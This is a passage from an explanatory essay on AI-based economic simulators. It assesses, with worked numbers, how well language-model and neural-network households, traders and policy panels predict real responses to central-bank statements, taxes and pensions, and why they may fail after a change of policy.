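For the two-year rate this was 0.47, so slightly more than half of the variation came from the choice of model. The average of the three models matched the market better than any single model did, which suggests that some of their differences cancel out. A bank could at least reject an edit that helps with only one model.

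Collodel notes that central banks may keep a statement ambiguous to avoid committing themselves too early or to accommodate differences among policymakers, so less disagreement is not always the right goal. Suppose an editor changes a draft that says rates will stay high for "some time" to say "until June". Forecasts would probably converge, but if inflation fell in April, the bank would have to either keep rates too high or abandon its commitment.

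### When the real traders use language models too

Lieberknecht (2025) reports in a presentation that the Bundesbank regularly uses MILA, a language-model tool, to review ECB communication and to check selected speeches by its governor before publication. MILA assesses the text and does not simulate traders. Lieberknecht cautions that AI tools need careful design and that quick versions can mislead.

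Trading firms also use language models to read central-bank statements, which makes a simulated reader a better stand-in for part of the market. If a firm's software sells bonds when Gemini rates a sentence as alarming, the central bank has good reason to test that sentence on Gemini. But the bank would then be writing partly for software, while households and journalists read the same words. Traders who knew the bank edited its statements this way might also trust their tone less and look elsewhere for signs of what the committee thinks.

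Widespread use of the same model could also make disagreement a less reliable predictor of volatility. If most firms used one model, and it interpreted a new phrase to mean three rate cuts, they would all buy bonds at once and interest rates would fall sharply. Collodel's method would record little disagreement and predict low volatility. Past conferences provide little evidence about this risk because people did most of the interpreting.

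### Google DeepMind's simulated policy assessment

Google DeepMind has used AI agents to compare policies for an economy transformed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. Its paper *Economic Policy for AGI* assesses 24 labour, welfare and tax interventions in scenarios from mild disruption to an economy that no longer needs human labour. It recommends a phased strategy built around a negative income tax, with support from targeted industrial policy. A negative income tax pays people with low earnings according to

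payment = guarantee − withdrawal rate × earnings

With a guarantee of $12,000 and a withdrawal rate of 50 percent, someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000, and payments end at $24,000.

The paper's abstract calls the method "automated, multi-agent evaluation", which suggests that the agents assess policies as a panel of experts would, rather than simulate people living under them. The abstract does not describe the agents' individual tasks, and it reports no check against human experts or the results of real policies.

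Researchers could check simulated households and simulated experts in different ways. A simulated household might predict that it would work five hours less a week under a negative income tax. Researchers could compare this with the results of experiments the US government ran between 1968 and 1982, in which recipients worked somewhat less. A simulated expert's verdict on the tax would include a guess about working hours, along with views on cost, fairness and political support. Even if the verdict matched that of human economists, both the simulated expert and the economists could be wrong about the hours. Simulated central bankers are also experts, but researchers can compare their votes with real ones.

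The recommended strategy is a "least regret" one. In decision theory, a policy's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best policy for that scenario. One common rule picks the policy whose largest regret across scenarios is smallest. The abstract does not specify which rule DeepMind used, but invented scores out of 10 show how such a choice works.

| Policy | Mild disruption | Hardly any jobs | Largest regret |
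|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Negative income tax | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Equal payments to everyone | 3 | 9 | 5 |

The negative income tax ranks first because it never scores far below the best policy. If its true score in the scenario with hardly any jobs is 3, not the 7 the agents gave it, its largest regret rises to 6 and equal payments rank first instead. Nobody has observed such an economy, so the score cannot be checked against data. Economists have written favourably about negative income taxes since Milton Friedman popularised the idea in 1962, and agents trained on this literature may favour the policy for that reason.

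The scores also depend on value judgments. In a DeepMind Institute essay with the same title, Jacobs and Imas (2026) judge eleven policies on how they affect people's agency and welfare, how well they hold up across scenarios, and how feasible they are. A government that cares most about welfare could rank the policies differently from one that cares most about agency, even if both accept every forecast. A government could have human economists score the same policies without seeing the agents' answers, then see where the scores differ.

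Public support is easier to measure directly. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports on a survey that asked real people about 79 economic policies and included arguments for and against them. CSAIP, a group that combines polling with policy design, cautions that the most popular policies may not be the best.

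## Simulators trained on records of human decisions

A general language model simulates a household from what people have written about households. Researchers can instead train a simulator on records of what real people earned, spent and chose. This might correct the size of simulated responses and restore the missing variety, since the records contain both. But people made those decisions under particular taxes and benefits, so a simulator that imitates them closely may be open to Lucas's objection again. In *HouseholdBench*, fine-tuning on ordinary spending helped less with responses to policy, which gives some reason for doubt.

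*Economic World Model* takes this approach furthest. Its simulated households are neural networks, not language models, and were trained only on survey interviews from the US. Mi and colleagues placed these households in a model economy and had a language model use the result to choose policies.

### Households learned from repeated interviews

The Consumer Expenditure Survey interviews the same household several times. Mi and colleagues trained one network on 32,401 pairs of interviews from 2014 to 2018 to predict spending, and another on 14,607 pairs to predict hours worked. Each network predicts a change and adds it to what the household did before:

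predicted spending = earlier spending + predicted change

A network trained only to reduce individual errors would predict decisions that are too similar across households. Mi and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any difference between the predicted and actual spread of decisions within groups defined by age and income.

For interviews from 2020 to 2024, the predicted and actual distributions of spending overlapped by 94.9 percent. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the measure compares whole populations, so swapping two households' predictions would not change it. Each prediction also starts from the household's real earlier spending. Repeating that figure might produce a high overlap too, but the paper does not report this comparison.

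Predicting changes is harder. The reported errors imply how much of the variation in those changes the networks explain:

share explained = 1 − (typical error / standard deviation of actual changes)²

| | 2014–2018 (training) | 2019 | 2020–2024 (test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in spending | 15% | 27% | 22% |
| Changes in hours worked | 22% | 7% | 11% |

In the test years, the networks' typical errors were 12 percent smaller for spending and 6 percent smaller for hours than those from predicting the average change for everyone. The spending network kept its accuracy through a pandemic and an inflation surge, which is encouraging, but the hours network lost most of its accuracy in 2019, before either began.

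Two of the errors matter for policy. About 24 percent of people in the test data worked no hours, but the network predicted this for only 7 percent, so a ministry using it could underestimate the cost of supporting people without work. And when households' incomes fell, the median predicted cut in spending was more than twice the actual median.

### Forecasts of the whole economy

Mi and colleagues then added a firm, a bank and a government, and tried 512 combinations of settings to find the one that best matched the US economy from 2015 to 2019. They started the simulation in 2014 and let it run without correction. They compared it with a 1999 model by the economist Mark Gertler of how government debt affects workers and retirees. The table shows typical errors for 2020 to 2024, roughly in percent for levels and in percentage points for annual growth.

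| | Level, trained simulator | Level, Gertler | Growth, trained simulator | Growth, Gertler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Consumption | 7.3 | 30.2 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Capital | 0.7 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Debt relative to GDP | 11.9 | 21.9 | 8.9 | 8.7 |

The trained simulator predicted levels much better than the other model, but it predicted growth better only for capital. Neither model predicted the fall in output in 2020. When the researchers restarted the simulator each year from current data, its 2024 forecasts for output, consumption and capital were within 0.8 percent of the actual values. US output grew by about 2.8 percent that year, so a forecast of steady 2 percent growth would have been about as accurate for output.

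### The one counterfactual with a real outcome

The researchers also ran experiments in which they imposed conditions on the simulation. Only the pandemic experiment can be compared with a real outcome. For it, they limited working hours in 2020 to 92 percent of what households had planned, and removed the limit in 2021. Output and consumption fell, while wages and debt relative to GDP rose, all as in the real economy.

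Most of those directions follow from the equations. In the model,

output = productivity × capital^α × labour^(1 − α)

so fewer hours must reduce output, make each remaining hour more valuable, and raise debt relative to GDP. Removing the limit would by itself raise hours by more than 8 percent, so some rebound was also likely. Consumption depends more directly on the trained households, and it grew by 3.1 percent in 2021, compared with 8.5 percent in reality. Hours and output came much closer. The researchers chose the 92 percent themselves, along with milder and harsher versions, and do not present it as an estimate of the real shock.

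The experiments on government borrowing have no such check. In one, debt rises to 180 percent of GDP by 2018 and then falls. Consumption rises at first in both the trained simulator and Gertler's model. But output rises by 0.1 percent in the simulator and falls by 0.5 percent in Gertler's model, where borrowing reduces the capital stock. The two models would give a finance ministry opposite answers about whether borrowing harms output, and Mi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot establish which is right.

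In a final experiment, a DeepSeek language model set taxes to raise GDP, with and without the simulator's help. With the simulator, simulated GDP was 8.9 percent higher by 2025, mostly because lower income taxes led simulated people to work 13.3 percent more hours. The same simulator helped choose the taxes and measured the gain, so the search could have favored taxes that scored well because of the simulator's errors. The gain also depends on hours worked, which the trained networks predict least well. When the goal was welfare instead, the language model chose higher taxes, and simulated GDP was 11.1 percent lower than without the simulator.

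### Choosing by probability

Changing the form of the answer is another way to recover variety. A *decision model* reads a description and a list of options and returns a probability for each option, without writing any text. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten decision models with eight language models. The decision models had no special training on human choices, and the paper proposes such training as a next step.

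In the first test, 1,000 personas based on respondents to a New York Fed survey said what they would do with 10 percent more or less income. Each question had seven possible answers, such as "Spend some and save some". The score is

divergence = Σ p(k) × log₂(p(k) / q(k))

where p(k) is the share of people who chose answer k and q(k) is the model's share. A perfect match scores 0. If people split evenly between two answers and a model splits 90 to 10, it scores 0.74.

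| | Divergence from human answers |
|---|---|
| Four leading decision models | 0.24–0.43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon and GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.55 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.66 |
| Six other language models | 1.22–2.47 |

Six of the eight language models did worse than chance at matching the public's answers. The decision models did clearly better, but the test pools all the personas' answers, so it does not show whether the answers came from the right households.

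In economic games, the decision models again came closer to the distribution of human choices, while the language models were better at giving typical human answers. The decision models may have come closer partly because they spread their predictions across the options. People's choices in several games were close to evenly spread, and on a scale of 0 to 100, the best decision model was only 2.4 points closer to them than giving every option the same probability would be. Jev, one of the four leading models, was further from people's choices than equal probabilities were.

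The third test is the most relevant to policy because it used real job applicants. In a 2017 study, Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais had applicants to a call centre choose between a standard job and a more flexible one at various wages. As the wage gap changed, the share of people choosing each job shifted gradually. The decision models reproduced this gradual shift, but the language models tended to switch abruptly from one job to the other.

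Suppose 1,000 workers are asked to take a pay cut in exchange for working from home, and the largest cut each would accept is spread evenly between $0 and $5 an hour. If the cut grows from $1.00 to $1.50, 100 of them change their minds. If every simulated worker has the same limit of $2.50, a labour ministry using the simulation would estimate that this increase affects nobody and that an increase from $2.25 to $2.75 affects all 1,000, when the correct number is 100 in both cases.

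The comparison leaves out the 25 to 30 percent of real applicants who seemed to choose without paying attention, something the models hardly ever did. All the human results were public before the models were trained, and Saxena and colleagues consider contamination likely.

### Half a billion personas and 1,060 households

*S2-MAS*, from the University of Hong Kong, combines decision models with training on human records. Its smallest model, YN-mini, began as Laya, an open decision model that did little better than chance in Saxena and colleagues' spending survey. Li and colleagues trained it on 2.9 million answers and facts from surveys of household finances, which raised its accuracy on new respondents from 60 to 75 percent. Always giving the most common answer to each question is 72 percent accurate, and none of the general-purpose models in the full comparison did that well. Using information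 about the individual therefore improved YN-mini's accuracy by only three percentage points over what the question alone allows.

The framework's 500 million personas are descriptions generated from survey statistics. Li and colleagues ran 12 million of them. Each persona decided whether to borrow for a purchase of 20,000 yuan and, separately, for one of 30,000 yuan, and an accounting program worked out the following 12 months. No real household faced this pair of offers. All 2.4 million simulated households headed by someone aged 65 or over put off the purchase both times, a pattern the researchers say needs checking against real demand. In a smaller version built from 207 records, offering more credit raised average spending by 17,148 yuan with English prompts and by 1,194 yuan with Chinese ones, a difference that running more personas would not resolve.

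The comparison with real policy uses 1,060 urban households. In October 2018 China raised the monthly income exempt from tax from 3,500 to 5,000 yuan and changed its tax brackets. This tax cut was worth 221 yuan per household by December. The simulated households chose their spending for September to December, and the researchers filled in the other eight months at each household's earlier rate of spending, so two-thirds of the year in every forecast is based on past behaviour. The table shows the average error in annual spending and how much the tax cut changed simulated spending.

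| | Average error (yuan) | Change in spending (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating earlier spending | 52,421 | |
| Perfectly rational household | 53,128 | +250 |
| YN-master-9B | 51,312 | −904 |
| YN-Lite-4B | 53,990 | +503 |
| YN-mini | 72,430 | −2,006 |

YN-master-9B made the best forecasts, 2 percent better than assuming that households would repeat their earlier spending, yet its households cut their spending when their taxes fell. YN-Lite-4B's households spent more than twice what they gained. YN-mini, which made all the choices for the 12 million personas, had the largest error and the largest response in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues also have not shown that the training records excluded the 1,060 households.

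The tax cut was too small for this test to reveal how people responded to it. The average error in predicted spending is more than 200 times the gain from the tax cut, so predicting the response perfectly would barely improve a model's score. If spending stays this hard to forecast, researchers would need nearly six million real households with the tax cut, and as many without it, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the extra spending if people spent the whole gain.

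### Predicting enrolment from past enrolment

A pension model built at Tsinghua University scored much higher but raises a similar problem. Chinese workers without a regular employer can stay out of the public pension system, join a cheap basic scheme, or pay more for the scheme that covers employees. In *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model to predict this choice, using a 2019 survey of 15,672 workers and the pension rules of each worker's home province.

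Their measure is

score = 0.6 × accuracy on joining + 0.4 × accuracy on the type of scheme

where each accuracy is an F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.93 on 2,350 workers held back from training and averaged 0.75 on four other surveys from 2017 and 2018. Claude Opus 4.6, without fine-tuning, did about as well on both. The researchers compared their model only with other language models, so it is unclear whether a simple regression would have matched it.

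The prompt includes whether workers had already joined and how many years they had paid. In one example, a woman with an income of 3,000 yuan a year had contributed for 14 of the 15 years she needed to qualify, and the model correctly predicted that she would stay in the basic scheme. If the government raised the requirement to 20 years, she might stop paying, but the record of her past contributions in the prompt would still suggest that she would stay.

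Li and colleagues did not test any policy changes and leave systematic tests to future work. The model writes an explanation for each prediction, and a panel of 27 people, mostly with backgrounds in economics, insurance or public administration, preferred these explanations to those of two other models. But when the model that supplied the training explanations predicted wrongly, the researchers gave it the right answer and had it write a new justification. The explanations, even when convincing, are therefore poor evidence of why people enrol.

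### Whether trained behaviour survives a change of policy

Records of past decisions combine situations that people treat differently. Suppose households spend 20 percent of an income gain they expect to be temporary and 90 percent of one they expect to last. If four-fifths of the gains in the training data were temporary, a simulator that sees only their size will learn a marginal propensity to consume of

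0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.34

The simulator will also pass a test on later years with the same mix. If the government then announces a permanent tax cut worth $10 billion a year, the simulator will predict $3.4 billion of extra spending, but the true figure is $9 billion. This is the same mistake as in Lucas's tax-credit example, and more interviews would not correct it, because they would only make the 0.34 more precise.

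*Economic World Model* seems exposed to this problem. Its networks use a household's characteristics, recent changes in its circumstances and its earlier decisions, and the paper mentions no input for how long the household expects a change to last. Training on changes instead of levels helps the networks learn how people adjust, but only to the kinds of change in the data. *S2-MAS* gives its models information about the coming tax cut, yet their results differ on whether spending rises or falls.

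Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, tested the problem in artificial economies, where the true effect of a new policy is known. Simulators trained under one policy rule predicted well under that rule but could fail badly under another. Training on the same amount of data from many policies and rare events reduced the error after a policy change by a factor of 10 to 280 in the economies where the new rule led to unfamiliar conditions. The variety of policies therefore mattered more than the number of observations. Mi and colleagues trained on data from years that include only one major federal income-tax reform, which took effect in 2018.

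Xu knew the equations of each economy and so could generate data under any policy. A government that used equations to generate its missing data would be relying on an economist's assumptions about how people respond to new policies, which the simulator was supposed to replace. The missing data matter less for the modest policy changes that Kitagawa and Martinalli discuss.

A better design would separate what people expect from what they do about it. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies*, set out a plan for economic simulators with two such steps:

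new belief = B(old belief, circumstances, policy)

decision = π(circumstances, new belief)

If the second step, from expectations to spending, stays the same when policy changes, researchers need to relearn only the first. To train the two steps separately, they would need surveys that record both what each household expects and what it spends. Han and colleagues find that simulators with validated economic mechanisms are still rare.

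Researchers could test any of these simulators against past reforms. They could train networks like Mi and colleagues' on interviews from before 2008, then compare the predictions with the measured response to that year's stimulus payments. A match would be more convincing than one from a language model, because a network trained only on those interviews could not have learned the published estimates. For the pension model, researchers could train on data from before some provinces changed their subsidies, then compare the predicted effect on enrolment with actual enrolment in those provinces and in provinces that left their subsidies unchanged.

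A simulator that passed several such tests on one-off payments would deserve some trust for the next one-off payment, but much less for a permanent tax cut.
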